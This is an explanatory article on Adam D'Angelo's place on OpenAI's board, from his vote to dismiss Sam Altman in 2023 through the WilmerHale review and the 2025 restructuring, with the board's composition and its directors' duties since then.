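# Adam D'Angelo on the OpenAI board after the WilmerHale review and the restructuring

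## Who is Adam D'Angelo, and why did he stay on the board in November 2023?

Adam D'Angelo is an American technology executive who has been on OpenAI's board since 2018. He was Facebook's first chief technology officer and left in 2008. The next year he co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora with Charlie Cheever, a former Facebook engineer. He ran Quora until November 2026, when John Peacock became chief executive and D'Angelo became executive chair. Quora also owns Poe, an app launched in December 2022 that gives users access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI. This creates a possible conflict of interest with his OpenAI board seat.

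Outside the technology industry, people mostly know D'Angelo as one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Within five days, Altman had a deal to return and the other three directors were set to leave the board. D'Angelo kept his seat and still holds it. On its face, it is odd that he stayed on to oversee Altman, whose return was a defeat for everyone who had voted to remove him.

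### A board with the power to dismiss

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors while capping their returns. The nonprofit owned and controlled this arm (Fortune, 2024), so its directors could hire and fire the chief executive of a business in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Microsoft had no board seat, but its 2019 investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, according to court documents that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed in early 2026. The choice of chief executive remained with the board. The bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

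In November 2023 the board (the "prior board") had six members. It had started the year with nine, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left and OpenAI did not replace them. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were founders who worked at OpenAI. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* describes the other three as independent members. They were D'Angelo, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at the Rand Corporation.

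OpenAI uses "independent" narrowly, to mean a director who is not one of its executives. Such a director can still run a company that buys from OpenAI or competes with it, and critics often apply a stricter test.

The board had six members, so dismissing Altman required at least four votes. Altman and Brockman were not going to vote against themselves, so the plan needed Sutskever and all three independent directors, including D'Angelo, and would have failed if he had refused.

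### Sutskever's memo, and who asked for it

Most of what is now public about the prior board comes from thousands of pages of messages and sworn testimony produced in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft for betraying the nonprofit's mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury found for OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse reported. The best evidence about D'Angelo's part in Altman's firing is in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 1, 2025.

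Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until the run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He talked to the three independent directors, then wrote them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

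Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever which of the independent directors had requested the memo. "It was most likely Adam D'Angelo," Sutskever answered, but he could not say when. Asked for D'Angelo's words, he said it was "something like" a question about whether he had screenshots. He then said that the request came from "either Adam or the three of them together, I don't remember".

Sutskever was sure that the independent directors discussed the subject with him and then asked him for the material, but he was not sure that D'Angelo asked on his own. His account therefore does not establish that D'Angelo commissioned the memo. He is the only witness who has been quoted on the point, and he was recalling a conversation from two years earlier.

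D'Angelo's motive is also unclear from the testimony. His request for screenshots is equally consistent with wanting proof that the chief executive lied, as a director should after hearing such a claim, and with having already made up his mind and wanting a file to justify it. The board's worries began before the memo. Toner testified at the trial that the concerns of Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had materially advanced worries the board already had, according to Field in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

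The directors' handling of the memo reflects less well on them. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her stories with the people involved because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested several employees the board might want to interview, but he recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing any of them. Looking back, he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". That criticism fits D'Angelo less well than it might fit others. He had been an OpenAI director for five years and had run a company for longer, so he was well placed to notice if the independent directors skipped obvious checks.

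### From the dismissal to the interim board

On November 16 the four directors signed a document firing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours.

One option the board considered over the weekend was a merger with Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever opposed it. He testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that "none were unsupportive". This suggests D'Angelo was willing to consider it, though Sutskever singled out only Toner, as the most supportive. The talks were very short and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

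Executives and investors were meanwhile working to get Altman back. On Sunday, November 19, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported for Bloomberg that negotiations had stalled over the board's makeup and role. In texts to Murati that night, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it would not work. Altman also asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she, as interim chief executive, had rehired him, and she said yes. The texts that Field quotes do not specify the configuration D'Angelo had in mind, and they describe his efforts as Altman saw them during the dispute.

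Those efforts failed that night. The board passed over Altman and named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. D'Angelo's vote on Shear is not public.

The staff then decided the outcome when more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He had heard OpenAI's executives tell the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner reply that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. In his deposition, he said he could imagine extreme cases where she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. After he changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were the only directors still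 resisting Altman's return.

On Tuesday, November 21, Altman was discussing candidates for a new board with Microsoft's leaders in a message thread. GeekWire published an unredacted version of the thread when it became a trial exhibit in May 2026. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a longtime Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. By evening Altman had proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive, without a board seat.

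Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too mercurial and the plan too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He was responding to a concern about Summers, so his complaint is poor evidence of what he thought of D'Angelo. GeekWire's two accounts of the thread include no objection to D'Angelo.

OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" on these terms that night, with Taylor as chair, and Fortune (2023) noted that D'Angelo was the only returning member of the board that had dismissed Altman. The company made the arrangement official on November 29 and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board, according to Fortune (2023). The three men were an interim board whose main task was to find and appoint a larger one.

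### Why D'Angelo and not the others

The only reason reported at the time for D'Angelo's staying came from unnamed people, who said he remained so that the prior board would have some representation on the new one. This continuity explanation is thinly sourced, but it fits the negotiations. Altman had insisted more than once that every director who had backed his removal should resign. If that was his opening demand, D'Angelo's seat looks like a concession Altman made to reach a deal, though this is an inference that no public document has so far confirmed.

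The other common explanation is that D'Angelo was the go-between. CNBC's *Sam Altman's back* said that he "reportedly played a major role" in the talks that brought Altman back, and a Bloomberg profile, which the newsletter Ben's Bites summarised as *A profile of Adam D'Angelo, who will remain on OpenAI's board*, called him a key figure in them. Altman's texts have since given these reports some support by showing D'Angelo talking to Altman and Nadella on one side and to his fellow directors on the other. It is therefore fairly well established that he negotiated, but it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that he kept his seat because of this or because both sides trusted him. Altman was willing to propose him, and the departing directors were willing to leave him there. Toner publicly wished "the incoming board of Adam, Bret, and Larry" well, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of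 the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, but this should not carry much weight because people say such things when they leave boards.

Another possible explanation is that D'Angelo was the only one of the four with whom Altman had no personal fight. Sutskever had written the case against Altman and then disowned the result, which made him hard for anyone to rely on. Toner had a long-running quarrel with Altman. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and Altman responded by trying to get her off the board. The dispute also involved McCauley. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, which McCauley had never said, according to a 2025 book on Altman by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discusses an excerpt from the book in *OpenAI #12*. His long list of the disputes behind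 the dismissal does not mention D'Angelo. However, nobody involved has been quoted as giving this reason for D'Angelo staying, and it is inferred from what other people's accounts leave out.

There is also some dispute about who chose to keep D'Angelo. At the trial, Molo showed Altman texts in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor had discussed directors who would suit all three of them, and used the texts to question whether the nonprofit's board controlled anything. Altman answered that he had needed assurances before coming back, but that the board that fired him had appointed the new members and rehired him, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Altman is right about the formal power, but Molo's point about leverage is hard to dismiss, because by then the directors faced losing almost every employee to Microsoft, which had estimated the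 cost of the move at roughly $25 billion. The new board needed the consent of both camps, whichever of them first suggested D'Angelo, so his survival is weak evidence that he had gone over to Altman and equally weak evidence that the prior board left him behind as a check.

D'Angelo's own account would help most, but it is missing. Press reports on the depositions unsealed in early 2026 list those of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley, but not his. Molo asked Sutskever why the board had decided to resign and reinstate Altman, but the transcript shows no response on that page. The exhibits are also biased. GeekWire pointed out that the documents released in early 2026 were a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support its claims, and Musk was not suing D'Angelo.

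One term of the settlement limited what D'Angelo could do with his seat. Altman had agreed to an investigation of the events around his dismissal, and Taylor would handle it under the plan Altman described to Microsoft. Taylor and Summers later chaired the Special Committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The two new board members therefore oversaw the review of Altman's dismissal, for which D'Angelo had cast one of the four votes.

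## What did the WilmerHale review find, and how far can it be relied on?

WilmerHale concluded that the prior board had the right to dismiss Altman but was not obliged to. The Special Committee published this conclusion on March 8, 2024, in a summary a few paragraphs long, and Altman got his board seat back the same day. WilmerHale's reasoning has never been published, and the firm reportedly never wrote a report. The review is therefore fairly good evidence of what the prior board was allowed to do and how it acted, but poor evidence on whether Altman had misled the directors, which was their stated reason for dismissing him.

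### How the lawyers worked

The journalist Ronan Farrow said in a Decoder interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, that the directors who were leaving in November 2023 had demanded an inquiry. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reports that Taylor and Summers interviewed "several leading law firms" and picked two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin. The Special Committee hired the firm on December 8. OpenAI wrote when it announced the results that the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews, with members of the prior board, its advisers, executives and others, and had reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They briefed the Special Committee several times during the review.

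Accounts of the review's scope conflict. OpenAI says the lawyers evaluated the management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior board, plus others they found themselves. *An OA update*, a forum post from shortly before the result, repeated hearsay that the inquiry dealt narrowly with the firing and that witnesses were not promised confidentiality. The confidentiality claim matters a good deal if true, because any employee who spoke against Altman would have been criticizing the person who was again running the company.

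Some lawyers doubted the review from the start. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at Carlton Fields, said that it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. The review had barely begun and he was guessing at its purpose, so his remark is only a reason to look closely at the result.

Taylor and Summers had not been on the prior board, so they were not judging their own conduct. But they did have a stake in the outcome, because they had joined under a settlement that put Altman back in charge, and a finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis they had come in to end.

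### What WilmerHale found

The Special Committee was WilmerHale's client and released the summary, so the public has only the client's account of the findings. The findings are carefully worded, and several are narrower than they look.

WilmerHale traced the dismissal to "a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman". This wording leaves open who was at fault. The directors might have stopped trusting Altman because he deceived them or because they misjudged him. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it escalated into a firing.

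The lawyers also examined the prior board's public statement of November 17, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid. They concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This supports the directors, including D'Angelo, because many people suspected at the time that they had a secret reason. But the finding is about what the directors believed, so it would be true even if they were wrong about Altman's candour.

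WilmerHale also found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company told investors, customers or business partners. This list omits the directors' actual complaint, which was about what Altman told the board. Toner had already denied one of the excluded motives, writing after she left the board that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Fortune (2023) reported.

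WilmerHale's exclusion of "product safety or security" is consistent with Sutskever's later testimony only if read narrowly. A director can have no worry about any particular product and still think that a chief executive who withholds information is dangerous at a company building powerful AI. Sutskever testified in 2026 that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. So at least one of the four votes had something to do with safety in this broader sense.

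The harshest findings are about process. The review found that the prior board acted on "an abridged timeframe", gave no advance notice to key stakeholders, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to answer its concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. These findings are the easiest to believe, because Sutskever later agreed under oath that the process was rushed, and within days of the dismissal nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. They apply to D'Angelo as much as to the other three directors.

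Most of the confusion about the review comes from one sentence, in which the lawyers accepted that dismissing Altman was within the prior board's "broad discretion" but added that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that the board could lawfully dismiss him or keep him. The lawyers did not find whether the dismissal was justified, so Gerut misread the sentence in taking it to mean that the board should not have fired Altman.

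The summary contains no standard for what would have required Altman's removal, so it doesn't show whether WilmerHale found that he lied to the board. If the lawyers thought that lying to the board would require a chief executive's removal, they cannot have found that he lied. But if they had in mind something like fraud, he could have misled the directors repeatedly without meeting that standard.

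### The decisions of March 8, 2024

The board endorsed the November 21 decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, as the Special Committee had recommended, and expressed "full confidence" in both. Altman rejoined the board. Gerut reported that Brockman would too, but he did not.

The board also elected three new directors, whose careers OpenAI (2024) described at some length:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had been chief executive of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020 and chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, before that. At the biotechnology company Genentech she had helped lead the development of the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. She brought experience of running a large nonprofit.
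- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, had been general counsel of Sony Corporation and president of Sony Entertainment. She had earlier represented Bill and Hillary Clinton in private practice, and she sat on three public companies' boards.
- Fidji Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had previously been in charge of the Facebook app. She brought experience of consumer products and advertising, and a seat on the board of the e-commerce company Shopify.

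None of the new directors had a background in AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until late 2024, testified at the Musk trial that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Their careers support her point, but the new directors were better suited to addressing the weakness WilmerHale had identified, which was that the board did not know how to handle a crisis at a large company.

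For D'Angelo the arithmetic changed. He had been one of three directors and was now one of seven, and Altman had a vote again.

On the same day, the board announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and additional committees, including one for mission and strategy. The hotline addressed a real problem, since in 2023 senior executives had complained about Altman to directors in secret. Of these changes, the conflict-of-interest policy mattered most for D'Angelo, whose company sold access to OpenAI's models and to those of its rivals. The announcement gave none of the policy's terms, so outsiders could not tell when he would have to recuse himself.

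### Toner and McCauley against Taylor and Summers

The argument about the review became public in the last week of May 2024. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that they stood by their decision to remove Altman, Business Insider reported. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks since the dismissal, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board and of "outright lying" to it. She said, for example, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

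Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on May 30. They rejected the two women's claims, pointed out that both had given "ample input" to WilmerHale, and regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had covered. They also answered the point about ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had released it as a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", a phrase quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

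Their reply overstated the review's finding. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of ai safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement", but the published finding covers only what motivated the directors and mentions only product safety and security. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called this part of the reply an attack on a straw man, since the prior board had complained of a lack of candour and had never claimed an immediate safety emergency. He is right about the prior board's statement, though Toner and McCauley had brought AI safety into the debate by 2024.

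The other weakness is that Taylor and Summers were vouching for Altman on the basis of six months of nearly daily contact with the company, all of it after his return. A chief executive who has just lost his job for lack of candour has strong reason to be open with the next directors, so their good experience is weak evidence of how he treated the previous board. They did have one advantage over their critics, having heard WilmerHale's findings in full.

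### The missing report

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman by Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). They also reported that the WilmerHale inquiry had not produced a written report, as the newsletter Tech Brew noted. The lawyers had delivered their findings orally. On Decoder, Farrow contrasted this with Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed in accounting scandals. Their internal inquiries ended in long published reports.

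A company can have an innocent reason for not putting findings in writing. Musk had already sued OpenAI when the review ended, and companies in litigation often avoid creating documents that an opponent could try to obtain. But without written findings, nobody can check whether the published summary is accurate.

It is unclear who heard the findings. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the relevant passages of the article. Altman told the reporters he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said doubts about the review's integrity could lead to what one called "a need for another investigation". Many current and former employees were shocked at how little OpenAI had disclosed.

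Most of these sources are anonymous, and the person accusing Altman of lying may have had a grievance. The remark about another investigation is harder to dismiss because it came from a board member. The reporters did not name that person, and nothing in the quoted passages suggests it was D'Angelo.

Thezvi thinks the investigation was "mostly fake". He reads the article as saying that Taylor and Summers had the lawyers concentrate on possible crimes and looked for a way to acquit Altman. If so, "did not mandate removal" might mean little more than that WilmerHale found no crime. But he is a hostile reader, and "fake" is too strong for an inquiry that criticised the prior board's process in terms that board's own members have since partly accepted. "Unverifiable" would be fairer, because there is no report and the findings survive mainly in the memories of the lawyers and the few people they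 briefed. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reports that Summers left the board in November 2025.

### What witnesses said under oath

The Musk trial in spring 2026 was a chance to test the review in public, and Taylor testified on May 11. Press coverage of the trial includes no testimony about WilmerHale's work, but it does include sworn evidence on whether the directors had good reason to distrust Altman, a question the published findings leave open.

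McCauley testified by video that the prior board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, which The Mendocino Voice listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. She said his behaviour led to "repeated crisis events" and described a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). In a similar case, described in *New Yorker* passages that thezvi quotes, McCauley learned from an employee that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. Altman had just spent hours briefing the board and had not mentioned it.

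Incidents like these help explain how WilmerHale could find no concern about product safety while former directors kept talking about safety. In both incidents, the complaint was that Altman had said something false, or nothing, about a safety check. Calling this a safety issue or a trust issue is largely a matter of labels, and WilmerHale's summary treated it as a trust issue.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and lies about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed facts they hoped to prove. His opinion is compatible with WilmerHale's, because a board can refuse to tolerate such conduct without dismissing the chief executive.

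Altman denied the central charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board" and putting the conflict down to "misunderstandings", Wang reported. The verdict did not settle whether he had been honest with his directors in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, KTVU reported, and the jury could side with them on that point alone.

### D'Angelo on both sides

D'Angelo was the only director who had both cast one of the four votes that WilmerHale examined and served on the board that declared its full confidence in Altman.

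OpenAI has never published a list of the Special Committee's members. Taylor and Summers chaired it, and the board had only three directors when the committee hired WilmerHale, so D'Angelo was either its third member or the one director outside it. He was more likely outside it, because OpenAI described the committee as making a recommendation to "the full Board", which suggests that the board included someone who wasn't on the committee. It would also have been improper for him to supervise an inquiry into his own conduct. He was probably a witness instead, since OpenAI thanked "current and former Board members" for cooperating and he was the only current member who had taken part in the dismissal.

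D'Angelo probably voted to endorse Altman in March 2024, but OpenAI's statements don't confirm it. Taylor said, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." "We" probably meant the board, but it could have meant the Special Committee, to which OpenAI attributed the same full confidence in a separate passage. OpenAI did not publish a vote count or say whether anyone abstained. It is also unclear how much D'Angelo had heard about the review by then. OpenAI mentioned briefings only to the committee, and Altman's disputed claim about oral briefings concerned directors who joined after his return, not D'Angelo. He may have relied on what the committee's two members told him.

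D'Angelo has not publicly explained how he got from the first vote to the second. The lawyers may have persuaded him that the case against Altman was weaker than it had looked. Or he may have thought all along that Altman had misled the board, but concluded from the staff revolt that OpenAI could not survive without him. He could consider Altman the right leader in March 2024 without believing it was wrong to dismiss him four months earlier, and he could use WilmerHale's findings to defend both votes. Of the three directors D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers, only D'Angelo had seen Sutskever's memo when the prior board acted on it, so he was better placed than the other two to judge whether the lawyers had dealt with its contents.

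## What has D'Angelo's seat involved since OpenAI restructured?

Since OpenAI completed its corporate restructuring on October 28, 2025, D'Angelo has sat on two boards, those of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's products. He also serves on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model. These roles give him considerable formal power, but there is almost no public evidence of how he uses it. The votes easiest to attribute to him are the rejection of a takeover bid by Musk and the approval of the restructuring, both of which OpenAI called unanimous.

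### From the first plan to the verdict

OpenAI originally wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Under the plan it announced in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must by law pursue a stated public purpose and weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, opposed the plan. According to its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any minority shareholder.

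In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board rejected the offer. OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit that month, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that the *Financial Times* had given fending off a takeover as a possible motive. The nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors may therefore have begun partly as a defence against Musk.

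The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more leverage than Musk because they supervise charities that are incorporated or hold assets in their states. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had opened a review in October 2024. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had dropped its plan to free the company from the nonprofit's control, and credited talks with both offices and with civic leaders. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars to serve its users. He said it would replace its system of capped returns with ordinary stock, which gave OpenAI the simpler shares it wanted for raising money.

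The reversal did not satisfy some critics, including a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Negotiations with the two states continued until late October, when Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

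Taylor (2025) announced the completed deal on October 28 in *Built to benefit everyone*. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the board approved the terms unanimously, so D'Angelo voted for them unless he was absent or recused himself. The evidence for this vote is firmer than the evidence for his vote on Altman's return to the board in March 2024, but it doesn't show what he argued for during the ten months in which the plan changed.

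Musk was also trying to stop the conversion in court. A federal judge refused to block it in March 2025 but offered him an early trial. Bonta's office declined to join the suit because it did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). After the deal closed, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Musk lost at trial in May 2026, so the restructuring stands. But the jury may have decided only that he sued too late, so the result does not show that the restructuring was good for the charity.

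### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and lets it remove them at any time. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create most other kinds of shares that can vote on directors. D'Angelo has a vote on all of these matters as a Foundation director. The Foundation's board would also decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

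When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed over caution.

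Current ownership stakes may be different. OpenAI's structure page still listed only the closing figures in June 2026, and any stock issued since the closing would dilute the existing owners. Dilution would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares.

The Foundation's shares could help it block the removal of a director. Two-thirds of shareholders can also dismiss a Group director, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's certificate of incorporation. If each share carries one vote, removing a director whom the Foundation supported would have required about 90% of everyone else's shares when the restructuring closed, and therefore Microsoft's consent. D'Angelo was therefore well protected from removal by investors as long as the Foundation's board wanted to keep him.

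As a Foundation director, he also helps govern a charity that has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", its term for protection against the risks of AI. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to invest at least $1 billion within a year. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director in June 2026, which left more of the work to the board.

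### Who sits with him

Simo left the board and joined OpenAI's management in 2025, and Summers resigned that November. Meanwhile the board added six people after the appointments of March 2024. Their backgrounds differ a good deal:

- Paul Nakasone is a retired army general who ran the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.
- Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the safety and robustness of AI systems.
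- Adebayo Ogunlesi founded Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that BlackRock bought in 2024.
- David Vélez founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank.
- Robin Vince runs BNY, an American bank more than 240 years old.
- Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and became an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

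| Director | Joined | Role at OpenAI Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Director | Member |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Chair | Left in 2024 |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined March 2024 | Director and chief executive | Left in 2024 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Director | No |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Director | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director | Member |
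| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Non-voting observer | Chair |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Director | No |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Director | No |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Director | No |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Non-voting observer | Member |

In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointments of Vélez and Vince as preparation for a stock market listing. This is plausible, since OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public the month before (Inside Philanthropy, *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Sources conflict on Christiano's role. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) reports that he joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him, describes him as only an observer at the company.

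These numbers matter because the rule for dismissing the chief executive has changed. Dismissal now takes two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The article reports an analysis by Schizer, Musk's paid expert at the trial. His pay is a reason to be wary of his opinions, but less reason to doubt his account of the voting rule, which anyone with the bylaws can check.

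The table shows eight non-employee directors at OpenAI Group, so six would have to agree to a dismissal, and any three could prevent it. D'Angelo needed three allies in 2023 and would now need five. The Foundation's directors could in principle get around the rule by replacing members of the company's board with people willing to act. But most of them sit on that board and would be replacing themselves, and nobody could do it as quickly and quietly as the prior board dismissed Altman.

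### The duties of a director on both boards

D'Angelo has different duties in his two seats. As a Foundation director, he must serve the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. As an OpenAI Group director, he may also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. On those issues, both attorneys general insisted that Group's directors consider only the mission. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

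D'Angelo can consider investors' returns when OpenAI raises money or sets its prices, but he must ignore them when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Not For Private Gain welcomed this rule but regretted that it does not clearly cover other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The line will often be hard to draw, because postponing a launch is both a safety decision and a commercial one, and the same directors have to make it.

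The agreement with California also requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training in their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an officer of the for-profit company helps teach directors when to put the company's interests second. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, though the company's board decides who qualifies. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet state officials twice a year, and the company must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission.

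Both states wanted some directors to serve only the Foundation. Because Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, he had to stay off the company's board from the start, but he can attend the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who serve it alone. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline.

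California's slightly different wording could affect D'Angelo. The California Attorney General's agreement calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors had to leave the company's board by October 28, 2026. D'Angelo was one of several who could have done so. If it means a director on that date, Christiano's appointment meets the requirement. The OpenAI Foundation presented his appointment as building on its commitments to the two states and did not mention anyone giving up a seat, which suggests that OpenAI takes the second view.

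D'Angelo is very likely still on both boards in December 2026, though the lists that name him are several months old. OpenAI's structure page listed him on both in June, and a chart of the company by Palazzolo of the technology publication *The Information*, updated on July 16, also lists him as a director.

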